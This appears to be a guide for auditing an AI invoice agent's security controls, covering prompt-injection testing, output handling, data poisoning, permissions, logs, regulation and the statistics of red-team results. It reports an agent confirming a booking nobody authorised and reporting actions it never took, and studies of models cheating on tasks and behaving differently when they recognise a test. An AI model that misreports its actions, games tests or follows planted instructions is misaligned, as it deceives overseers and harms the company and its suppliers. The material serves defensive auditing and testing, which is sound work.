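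A control can also operate perfectly but be badly designed. The clerk may have approved every payment above the limit before it went out, as the policy requires, but seen only the agent's summary on the approval screen. The approval log would be complete, even though the clerk had little chance of spotting a forged invoice.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the kind of control. Fixed code should treat the same order the same way every time, so one thorough test may cover the year if the auditor can show that nobody changed the code or its settings. A clerk's attention varies, so the auditor needs examples from quiet weeks and month-end. For a detector, the auditor needs repeated tests and a dated record of model changes, because a provider can update the model without any action by the company.

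An auditor can use a short program to check every payment in the bank's records, rather than a sample, against its purchase order and the account on file. The program should use the account that was on file on the payment date, since someone could have changed the record before or after the payment.

Outside suppliers often provide a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines their controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers their operation over a period. If the firm that hosts the agent supplies only a Type 1 report, the auditor has no evidence from it that the controls worked over time. Even a Type 2 report may not cover agents, so the auditor has to check which controls the accountant tested.

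### What to ask for and what counts as failure

The table gives a starting point for each weakness. The test for output handling comes from a catalogue by AppSec Labs, a security company. The others come from OWASP's AI Testing Guide or the AI Exchange procedure.

| Weakness | Control objective | Evidence to request | Published test | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Outside text can't cause an action that the task doesn't allow | List of entry points and their writers; earlier test results with the number of attempts; blocked tool calls | Testing for Indirect Prompt Injection (guide) | A forbidden action finishes |
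| Insecure output handling | Every destination checks the model's text as it would a stranger's | List of destinations, including logs; schemas and encoding rules; code for the checks | Downstream Service Trust in Model Output (AppSec Labs) | A destination runs, fetches or acts on test text that it should have rejected |
| Data poisoning | Only approved people and programs can change the agent's data, and the company can undo changes | Source records; write permissions; change log; result of the last restoration | Testing for Fine-tuning Poisoning (guide); corpus poisoning test (AI Exchange) | An unapproved account changes data, an entry has no known source, or a marker survives restoration |
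| Excessive privileges | The agent has only the access its task needs, and its owner can withdraw it | Permissions granted and used; approved exceptions; cancellation dates | Testing for Agentic Behavior Limits (guide); direct tool calls (AI Exchange) | A forbidden call succeeds, unused access has no justification, or a cancelled credential still works |

### Testing for injection at every entry point

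Testers should begin by sending ordinary invoices through the isolated copy. OWASP notes that without this baseline, testers cannot tell whether a control failed under attack or had never worked. The same invoices can show how much legitimate work the defences delay.

The testers then put a harmless instruction into one entry point at a time, such as an instruction to add an invented reference code to the daily summary. A program can search each summary for the code, so the testers can repeat the test many times. OWASP recommends pairing each input with an automatic check like this one. It also recommends sending the input through the whole system instead of straight to the model, so that the test includes the company's filters.

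An auditor should test each of the email body, the attachment, the supplier record, the contract store, the agent's notes, the tool descriptions and the tool results. For the contract store, testers should upload a document containing a test instruction the way an employee would, then confirm that the search software retrieves it. If it doesn't, the model never sees the instruction, and the test can't show whether the model would have followed it. OWASP also advises planting test text in documents that rank low in the search results, since search software can return unexpected passages.

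A harmless instruction shows whether a stranger's text can reach and influence the model. It doesn't measure how often a real attack would work, because the model may add a code to a summary more readily than send out bank details. The isolated copy should also receive invoices that request a forbidden action, such as paying the marker supplier's unapproved account. Any resulting payment order would go only to the stand-in bank.

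Some test invoices should contain false information but no instructions. For example, an auditor can submit an invoice for €4,380 against an order for €4,200, with a plausible explanation for the difference, to test whether the agent or the payment tool checks the amount.

OWASP recommends testing single messages and longer exchanges separately, because an agent that resists one message may comply after several. For the invoice agent, testers could plant a false note in one session and send the matching invoice a few sessions later.

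The auditor has to decide before testing what counts as failure. If the reference code appears in the summary, the model has followed a stranger's instruction. The auditor should report how often this happens but not treat it as an automatic failure, because no current model can be guaranteed to resist such instructions and nearly every agent would fail. If the stand-in bank accepts a payment to the unapproved account, a control that the company relies on has failed, and one such payment is enough to fail the agent.

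OWASP's rule is more flexible. An agent fails a test if the harm would be unacceptable given how likely the attack is, but it can still pass after a successful attack if the company would detect the attack and respond in time. For the invoice agent, an alert the next morning may be soon enough if the payment is scheduled for the end of the month, but not if it leaves immediately. Before accepting that the company would respond in time, the auditor should check how long staff took to respond to real alerts during the year.

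OWASP lets testers set aside attacks whose consequences the company would accept. The auditor should ask for a list of these attacks and find out who approved it. Otherwise, the company could pass by leaving out the attacks that worked.

### A red-team exercise on a travel agent

*Securing AI agents* (2026), a white paper from the consulting firm Milliman, describes an exercise of this kind on a travel assistant that the firm built for the purpose. The assistant answered questions about holidays in Cornwall and could make bookings. Its main protection was an instruction-based filter that checked whether each request was about travel.

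In one test, a hotel owner added a false official notice to the hotel's database record. When a user later asked about rooms, the assistant reported that rival hotels had lost their licences. A check on users' messages could not detect the attack because the user's question was harmless. The invoice agent is exposed to the same attack wherever suppliers can edit their own records.

The security company DeepKeep then attacked the assistant through its public interface, without seeing the code, and reported nine findings. The booking agent inserted false records and added a column to the hotel table. In another case, the assistant confirmed a free night that nobody had authorised. An agent can report an action it never took, so testers should check the database or the stand-in bank instead of relying on the agent's reply. Auditors can do this more easily than DeepKeep could because they can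 ask for access to those records.

Milliman also tested DeepKeep's filter on users' messages. The filter blocked 94% of attacks and wrongly blocked 4% of legitimate requests, which met the agreed targets. But DeepKeep had an interest in the result, and a filter on users' messages wouldn't have examined the false hotel notice. The auditor should ask who chose the attacks, who sells the defence and which entry points the test left out.

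### Testing the people who approve

If the company relies on a clerk to stop bad payments, the auditor should test the clerk's review too. OWASP suggests checking whether urgent wording, confusing requests or a long run of approvals can lead reviewers to approve an action they would normally refuse. With management's permission, the auditor could add a few fictitious requests to the approval queue, linked to the stand-in bank so that a mistaken approval costs nothing.

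The year's approval log may already show a problem. If a clerk approved 60 payments in two minutes, the clerk could not have compared each invoice with its order. A year without refusals is harder to interpret. It could mean that the agent made no mistakes or that the clerk never looked. Comparing every payment with its purchase order would help to show which.

### Following the output to each destination

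The model's output often reaches systems beyond the application that requested it. AppSec Labs recommends tracing it into tickets, records, notifications, automatic messages to other systems, analytics and logs, and checking at each point whether the receiving software validates it or accepts it unchecked because it came from an internal source. In its catalogue, AppSec Labs notes that the receiving system is usually not the one under test, so testers have to trace the output deliberately. The catalogue labels these tests LLM05, OWASP's old number for output handling.

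Harmless text is enough for most of these checks.

| Destination | Harmless test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier database | Look up a fictitious supplier called O'Brien | The apostrophe causes a database error |
| Summary page | Include a word with web formatting code around it | The word appears in bold, so the page has interpreted the code |
| Links and images | Include the address of an image on the auditor's own server | The server receives a request that nobody clicked to make |
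| Payment tool | Submit an order with an extra field | The tool accepts it |
| Another agent | Put the harmless instruction in a comments field | The second agent follows it |
| Log viewer | Open the log entry that contains the formatted word | The viewer displays the word in bold |

Bold text on a summary page is a reason to read the page's encoding rules, but it doesn't prove that an attack would work, because the page might allow bold text on purpose and still block scripts. An apostrophe that causes no error also doesn't prove that the query is parameterised, so the auditor should confirm that in the code.

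Testers should also send some of this text directly to each destination, without going through the model. If the model happens to tidy up the formatting, an unprotected page could look safe during testing but might run what it receives after a model update.

### Checking data, memory and recovery

To assess the model itself, the auditor usually has to rely on the provider's statements about training data and the contract terms about model changes. The company can also keep a fixed set of old invoices with known correct decisions and run the model on them after every change. OWASP lists this kind of performance check as a way to detect whether poisoning has permanently altered a model, although it can miss a backdoor.

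The company controls its own stores, so the auditor can ask for much more. For the retrieval store, the auditor exports the list of accounts with write access and checks it against the people who are supposed to maintain the payment rules. The auditor then samples entries and traces each one to an author, a date and an approval, and also compares approved changes with the store to see whether someone left an old rule in place.

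Testers then try to change the data with the access a realistic attacker would have. Using an ordinary supplier's account, they try to add a document, alter a record and label a note as coming from the finance director. OWASP recommends forging labels such as the author and date to see whether the system trusts the text more than it should.

The auditor should also test read access by searching the store directly with a junior clerk's login and a manager's, then comparing what each can retrieve. Under OWASP's procedure, a store fails if its search software returns a document that the person isn't entitled to see, even if the model then doesn't use it.

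Companies seldom practise recovery, though it is easy to describe in a policy. In the isolated copy, testers plant a marker note and let the agent process invoices for several sessions, which gives it time to duplicate the note. They then ask the company's staff to restore the memory to a date before the marker was planted. The company fails the test if the marker is still in the memory, the search index or a temporary cache. Staff should also be able to identify every payment made after the agent retrieved the marker.

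### Comparing access granted with access used

The auditor exports every permission that the invoice agent holds and marks the ones it used during the period. Unused permissions need an explanation. A few may be justified, such as access to last year's orders that the agent needs only at year-end, but the rest should be removed.

The auditor has to compare the agent's permissions with its task as well as with the log, because an agent may regularly use broader permissions than it needs. For example, if the agent read the whole supplier table each time it needed a single record, the log would show heavy use of a permission that was too broad.

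OWASP recommends testing the limits by sending tool calls directly to the access checks, without going through the model. In the isolated copy, the testers use the agent's own credential to try to make a payment above the limit, pay an account that isn't on file and delete a supplier. All three attempts should fail. This test shows whether the access checks enforce the limits, because a rule that exists only in the system prompt can't stop a call that bypasses the model.

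Testing whether a credential can be cancelled requires a live demonstration. While the agent processes a batch of test invoices, the company's staff cancel its access, and the testers record how long the agent can still act. They also try any copies of the credential, such as one passed to another agent. For the period under audit, the auditor compares each credential's cancellation date with its last recorded use. Any use after that date means the cancellation failed.

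The invoice agent schedules payments in advance, so the bank could continue to pay its orders for days after the company shuts it down. A complete stop procedure has to cover the orders already waiting at the bank.

### Reading the logs

For monitoring, OWASP's *Input threats* recommends recording the date, time, user, inputs, outputs, system behaviour and model version. For an agent, the inputs should include the exact text in the context at each step. A log that records only a clerk's request and the final payment can't show that an attachment changed the amount.

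The simplest test is to choose a payment and trace it back from the bank's record. The auditor should be able to find the tool call, the permission check, the approval, the text the agent read and the email it came from. If the company can't trace a harmless payment this way, it probably couldn't investigate a fraud.

The auditor also needs to know whether the agent's log is complete. Every payment in the bank's own records should match an entry in the log. A missing entry could result from a technical fault or from someone using the agent's credential without going through the agent.

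OWASP advises testers to check that the agent can't suppress or alter log entries while under attack. *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, a summary of a guide from the Cloud Security Alliance, lists related tests, such as trying to evade tracing and checking whether investigators can still establish who was responsible for an action.

Logs that contain the full context also contain whatever attackers planted in it, so an auditor who uses an AI tool to search them could expose that tool to the same injection. The tool should have read-only access to a copy of the logs and no way to send anything out.

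Finally, the auditor can use the change log to find every change to the agent's prompts, model, tools or permissions and check whether the company repeated its tests afterwards. OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness*, an early-stage project that turns known abuse cases into repeatable tests, warns that small changes can bring back old failures without anyone noticing. If an agent received a new model in June, the tests it passed in January are weak evidence of how it behaves now.

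### What the law requires

The most directly relevant legal text is Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Its security provisions, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, call for measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, confidentiality attacks and inputs designed to cause a mistake. They don't name prompt injection, but it arguably counts as an input designed to cause a mistake.

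These requirements don't apply yet. EU legislators postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. An audit report that gives August 2026 as the start date for Article 15 is outdated.

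The invoice agent would probably fall outside Article 15 even then. Annex III covers uses such as hiring, policing and credit scoring for individuals, but not paying a company's suppliers. An agent that screened job applicants could have almost the same design and be subject to the full requirements.

For covered systems, meeting an official harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, but by October 2026 only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, offers an unofficial checklist. Its yes-or-no questions include whether the system's error rates are documented and whether tests under difficult conditions are complete and on record. The answers establish that a test report exists, but someone still has to judge the results.

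The Act makes the provider responsible for meeting Article 15, although Fraunhofer FOKUS describes the article as applying to deployers as well. Deployers have separate duties under the Act, such as keeping the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum would be too short for an annual audit, since the logs from the first half of the year might already be gone.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already applies if the supplier records include personal data, such as the names and bank details of self-employed tradespeople. It requires appropriate security, including, where appropriate, regular testing of whether the security measures work. It doesn't mention agents or specify how to test them, so the auditor has to turn to voluntary guidance for the details.

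### What voluntary guidance adds

OWASP's 2026 Agent Control Standard covers how to control and record an agent's actions while it works. In *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, Fogel (2026) dates the first public version, 0.1.0, to 27 May 2026. OWASP announced on 2 September that the standard had been donated to its GenAI Security Project.

The standard is based on hooks, points where the harness pauses before an action and passes the details to a separate program. That program can allow, refuse or change the action, ask someone, or postpone the decision. The standard also defines how to record these events and how to keep a current list of the agent's models, tools and data sources. An auditor could use that list for the inventory and the event records to reconstruct payments.

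The standard is still young. The roadmap in the *Agent Control Standard* repository describes version 0.1 as a public preview and leaves working sample software to later versions. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, helped write the standard and sells products that use it. Using the standard wouldn't show that a company's rules are sensible, because a program that allowed every payment could still use the hooks correctly. Auditors should check which "ACS" a supplier means, since Microsoft has published a separate Agent Control Specification.

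The US standards agency NIST is preparing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. Two will cover single agents and groups of agents. As of 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* listed neither as published, and the only draft material for a particular use was a January outline for predictive AI. A supplier therefore can't yet truthfully claim to meet a final NIST overlay for agents, but the existing catalogue still applies to the logins, networks and logs around an agent. The project was called COSAiS until an executive order told US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so searches under the old name may miss recent updates.

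Professional bodies offer broader material. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, first published in July 2025, lists 243 control objectives in 18 areas and can help an auditor find missing controls. The Institute of Internal Auditors' AI auditing framework, updated in 2024, covers governance, management and the role of internal audit, so it is more useful for deciding who should own a control than for testing an agent. ISACA, an association for IT auditors, introduced a qualification in AI auditing skills in 2025. All of these are voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires one.

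The guidance is weakest on how to show that a control kept working over time. OWASP's procedures explain how to test an agent and recommend repeating the tests, but they don't explain how to establish that a control worked every day of a past year. Auditors have to take that method from ordinary audit practice. NIST's overlays will focus on confidentiality, integrity and availability, so an auditor will probably have to add a separate objective for whether the owner can direct and stop the agent.

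OWASP and the Frontier Model Forum also disagree about how mature the testing methods are. OWASP presents its AI Testing Guide as the standard the field had been missing. Six months later, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that many agent security problems still lacked standardised benchmarks or methods for adversarial testing. Both can be right, since a shared list of tests doesn't make two companies' results comparable if they use different attacks and numbers of attempts. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of security, and OWASP asks whether the remaining harm is acceptable, but neither sets a maximum attack success rate for an agent to pass.

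## How much does a passed test prove?

A passed test shows that the tested attacks rarely or never worked against the tested system. It's much weaker evidence about other attacks, or about the same agent after an update. In Anthropic's July 2026 browser test, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with auto mode on in any of 129 scenarios. Even on generous assumptions, the true failure rate could still be about 2.3%.

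### The rule of three

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no successes at all is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Thirty clean trials give an upper bound of about 10%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

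For 129 scenarios, the bound is 3/129, or about 2.3%. The attackers had ten attempts at each scenario, so the bound applies to the share of scenarios they would break within ten attempts. Repeated attempts at one scenario aren't independent, so we can't treat all 1,290 attempts as separate trials and reduce the bound to 0.23%. In Anthropic's results for the older Opus 4.8 without safeguards, attackers broke 81 of the 129 scenarios. Independent attempts with the same average success rate would have broken about 126.

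One success would have raised the bound only to about 3.6%. Attackers broke one scenario against Opus 4.8 with auto mode, so the test can't show that Opus 5 is safer when both use auto mode. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that Opus 5's zero successes depend on auto mode. Without safeguards, attackers broke 11 scenarios when the model used extended thinking and 15 when it didn't.

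### When the bound itself is wrong

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and are a random sample of the attacks the agent will face, but the browser test met neither condition.

If scenarios are related, the test has fewer independent trials than scenarios. For example, if the 129 scenarios used only 20 techniques, and a model that resisted a technique once resisted it in every scenario, the test would have 20 independent trials and the bound would be about 14%. Anthropic doesn't break down the scenarios by technique, so readers can't make this correction.

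Anthropic also chose the scenarios, which it calls curated environments, so that the model always sees the attack. That's a sensible way to build a test, but a confidence bound covers only the error from random sampling, and these scenarios weren't randomly sampled. Different scenarios can give a very different number. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, puts the attack success rate against Opus 5 at 10.0%, plus or minus 4.2 points. PromptArmor is a security company with an interest in showing that agents are vulnerable, and it was comparing models, not testing Anthropic's protected browser product. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, but a company whose agent does office work shouldn't assume that Anthropic's zero applies to it.

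The invoice agent reads emails and PDFs and calls a payment tool, so it has little in common with the browser test. Some differences between a test and real use make the test harsher. Anthropic says its test attackers have unusual advantages, because real attackers seldom know the target system and risk detection with each attempt. Nobody can say in general whether such advantages outweigh the differences that make a test too easy.

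### From a failure rate to a number of incidents

Suppose the invoice agent reads 10,000 outside messages a month. The expected number of successful attacks is N × h × p, where N is the number of messages, h is the share that are hostile and p is the chance that a hostile message succeeds. Leaving out h and multiplying 10,000 by 2.3% gives 230, which is far too high because most messages come from honest suppliers.

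The table shows the results for two values of p, assuming that each hostile message succeeds or fails independently.

| Hostile share | Hostile messages a month | Chance of at least one success in a year, p = 2.3% | Same, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 24% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 94% | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | Almost 100% | 70% |

The 2.3% column is pessimistic in one way, because that bound allowed ten attempts per scenario and a message is a single attempt. Still, the share of messages that are hostile affects the answer as much as the success rate does, and companies rarely know that share.

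Published figures don't show how common injections are among the pages agents read. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,092,957 distinct web pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year, and judged that 58,036 (5.3%) contained a real injection. But a classifier or a search for suspicious phrases had already picked out all of these pages, so the share among all the pages the agent read is unknown and probably much lower.

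A company can't rely on a count of its detector's alarms either, because most may be false. The best general-purpose model that Chen and colleagues tried as a detector wrongly flagged about 14% of clean pages. Staff could read a random sample instead, but the rule of three applies to that too. If they found nothing hostile in 300 messages, the hostile share could still be 1%, or 100 messages a month.

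The hostile share can also change overnight. A thief who finds a message that works will send more like it.

### Many attacks that are really one

A supplier's claim that an agent survived thousands of attacks may mean little, as Zorz (2026) explains in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. Automated attack tools tend to find one trick that works, such as telling the agent that its task is already finished, and reuse it with new wording. The tools' checks, meant to force variety, measure differences in wording. The developers of one tool reported that it passed the check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

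Two tools in the PIPETTE study collected 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks, but by the study's own measure, both collections stopped gaining much variety early on. Ten thousand rewordings of a fake system notice are closer to one trial than to ten thousand, so an auditor should ask how many distinct techniques a test included and how many goals and entry points each technique covered.

### Attackers who keep trying

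Even a varied set of attacks is fixed once the test begins. Nasr and colleagues showed that passing such a test is weak evidence of security against attackers who adapt. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also concluded from its own experiments that tests of agent hijacking need to be adaptive.

Chen and colleagues took injections found on live websites and replayed them unchanged against browser agents. The injections succeeded on only a few percent of tasks. A program then revised each failed injection based on the agent's response. The revised injections succeeded on 79% of tasks on average and on 95% against the most vulnerable agent. The attacker in this test could reset the agent to the same starting point and study every failure, which an outsider emailing a malicious invoice can't do.

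A test result also depends on which models the attacker was trained against. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, tried to hijack Beam in 85 recorded agent sessions. Shade had been trained against Claude models, and the report warns against using the results to compare models. A good score for Beam could mean that it resists injection, or that Shade's training against Claude models made it less effective against Beam.

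A report of a passed test should state how many attempts the attacker made, what feedback the attacker received, and how much practice the attacker had and on which system. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on an automated attacker, reports the success rate by number of attempts, so readers can see whether the rate had levelled off or was still climbing when the testers stopped.

### The tested system and the running system

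Companies may run an agent in a configuration that nobody tested. Anthropic's table of browser results has one column for tests without safeguards and one for tests with auto mode. But Claude Cowork, the product in the test, always runs at least the detectors that screen incoming text. A customer who uses Cowork with auto mode off therefore has a level of protection between the two columns, and the table has no figure for it.

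The same setting can also make an agent safer in one task and less safe in another. Extended thinking cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding tasks, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in browser tasks. A company that turned on extended thinking because of the coding results could have made its browser agent easier to hijack.

Tests also miss attack routes nobody thought to include. According to Constantin, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Willison discussed an exploit in August in which the model never followed a planted instruction, because the weakness was in the environment around it. An agent could pass every injection test and still be open to that attack.

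### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

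Models may behave better when they suspect a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested this in a quick experiment on a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

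OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how agents responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct objective improved its results, and telling it a wrong one made them worse. That may partly explain peralice's result, since the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* found that open-source reasoning models also differ from one another.

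These studies covered cheating, compliance and general safety decisions, so they don't show whether test awareness would make an agent's results on an injection test too good or too bad. An auditor can reduce the problem by making the test invoices look like the company's real ones, with plausible supplier names and ordinary amounts. Controls outside the model don't have this problem, because a control such as a payment tool that rejects unknown accounts runs the same code in a test as in production.

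### Changing one thing at a time

When an agent fails a test, the company needs to know why it failed as well as how often. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents an "isolated-variable" method, which changes one thing and holds everything else constant.

If the invoice agent follows a planted instruction in a PDF but ignores a different one in an email, the cause could be the file type, the wording or the position of the text. The testers could put the same words in both places, run each version 200 times and compare how often the agent follows them. If it still follows the PDF more often, they can keep the PDF and vary the wording. Chen and colleagues applied the same principle in their benchmark by pairing each page that contains an injection with an otherwise identical page that doesn't. A detector therefore can't score well just by learning which topics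 or writing styles go with attacks.

The method has two weaknesses. Small samples mislead, since the difference between 5 and 10 successes in 20 runs could easily be due to chance. Some causes also work only in combination, as the opposite effects of thinking on Opus 4.8 show. After finding a likely cause, the testers should check it in the agent's other main tasks before changing a setting everywhere.

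### What an audit opinion can say

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. An audit opinion should therefore describe the test closely enough for a reader to see where the claim stops. For the invoice agent, it might read:

> From 2 to 13 November 2026, we tested version 4.2 of the invoice agent in an isolated copy, with the model version, thinking setting, detectors and permissions listed in the appendix. Two testers, who could see the agent's replies, made 200 attempts at each of 40 harmful goals through emails, attachments and supplier records. The model followed planted instructions in 24 attempts. None led to a payment to an account that was not on file. The rule that blocks such payments was in force from 1 January to 31 October, except for nine days in March, and we checked every payment made on those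 nine days. We did not test images or the provider's training data.

This opinion can be firm about the payment rule because that claim rests on code, change records and a complete check of payments. The claim about the model is less certain because it rests on samples. None of the 40 attack goals succeeded, but even if they were independent and representative, that result would only put an upper bound of about 7% on the success rate. They are neither, so this opinion gives the counts without a percentage.

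The auditor shouldn't write that the agent "is secure against prompt injection", because no current model can guarantee that. The auditor also shouldn't write that it "blocks 99.7% of attacks", because that figure comes from a test in which 24 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, and the rate may not hold for other attackers.

### When to test again

An opinion on one configuration stops applying when that configuration changes. How much to retest depends on what the change could affect.

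| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The model, its fallback model or its thinking setting | Injection at every entry point, and ordinary invoices |
| A detector or other safeguard | Injection with all the layers running together |
| A tool or its description | Injection through that tool, and direct calls to the access checks |
| A new source of outside text | That entry point and every action it can influence |
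| A wider permission or higher payment limit | The access checks and the largest possible loss |
| A new attack method or much stronger attacker | Injection with the new method |
| An incident or near miss | The control that failed and any others that depend on it |

A new attack method can make an earlier test result obsolete even if the company has changed nothing. This happened to Opus 5's coding results when Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade. Someone at the company therefore has to follow published attacks as well as its own change log.

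Some changes don't need the full set of tests. Adding a supplier through the usual checks doesn't change the agent's configuration. After removing a permission, staff mainly need to confirm that the agent can still do its work. But a provider may update a model without telling its customers, so the opinion should also carry an expiry date.
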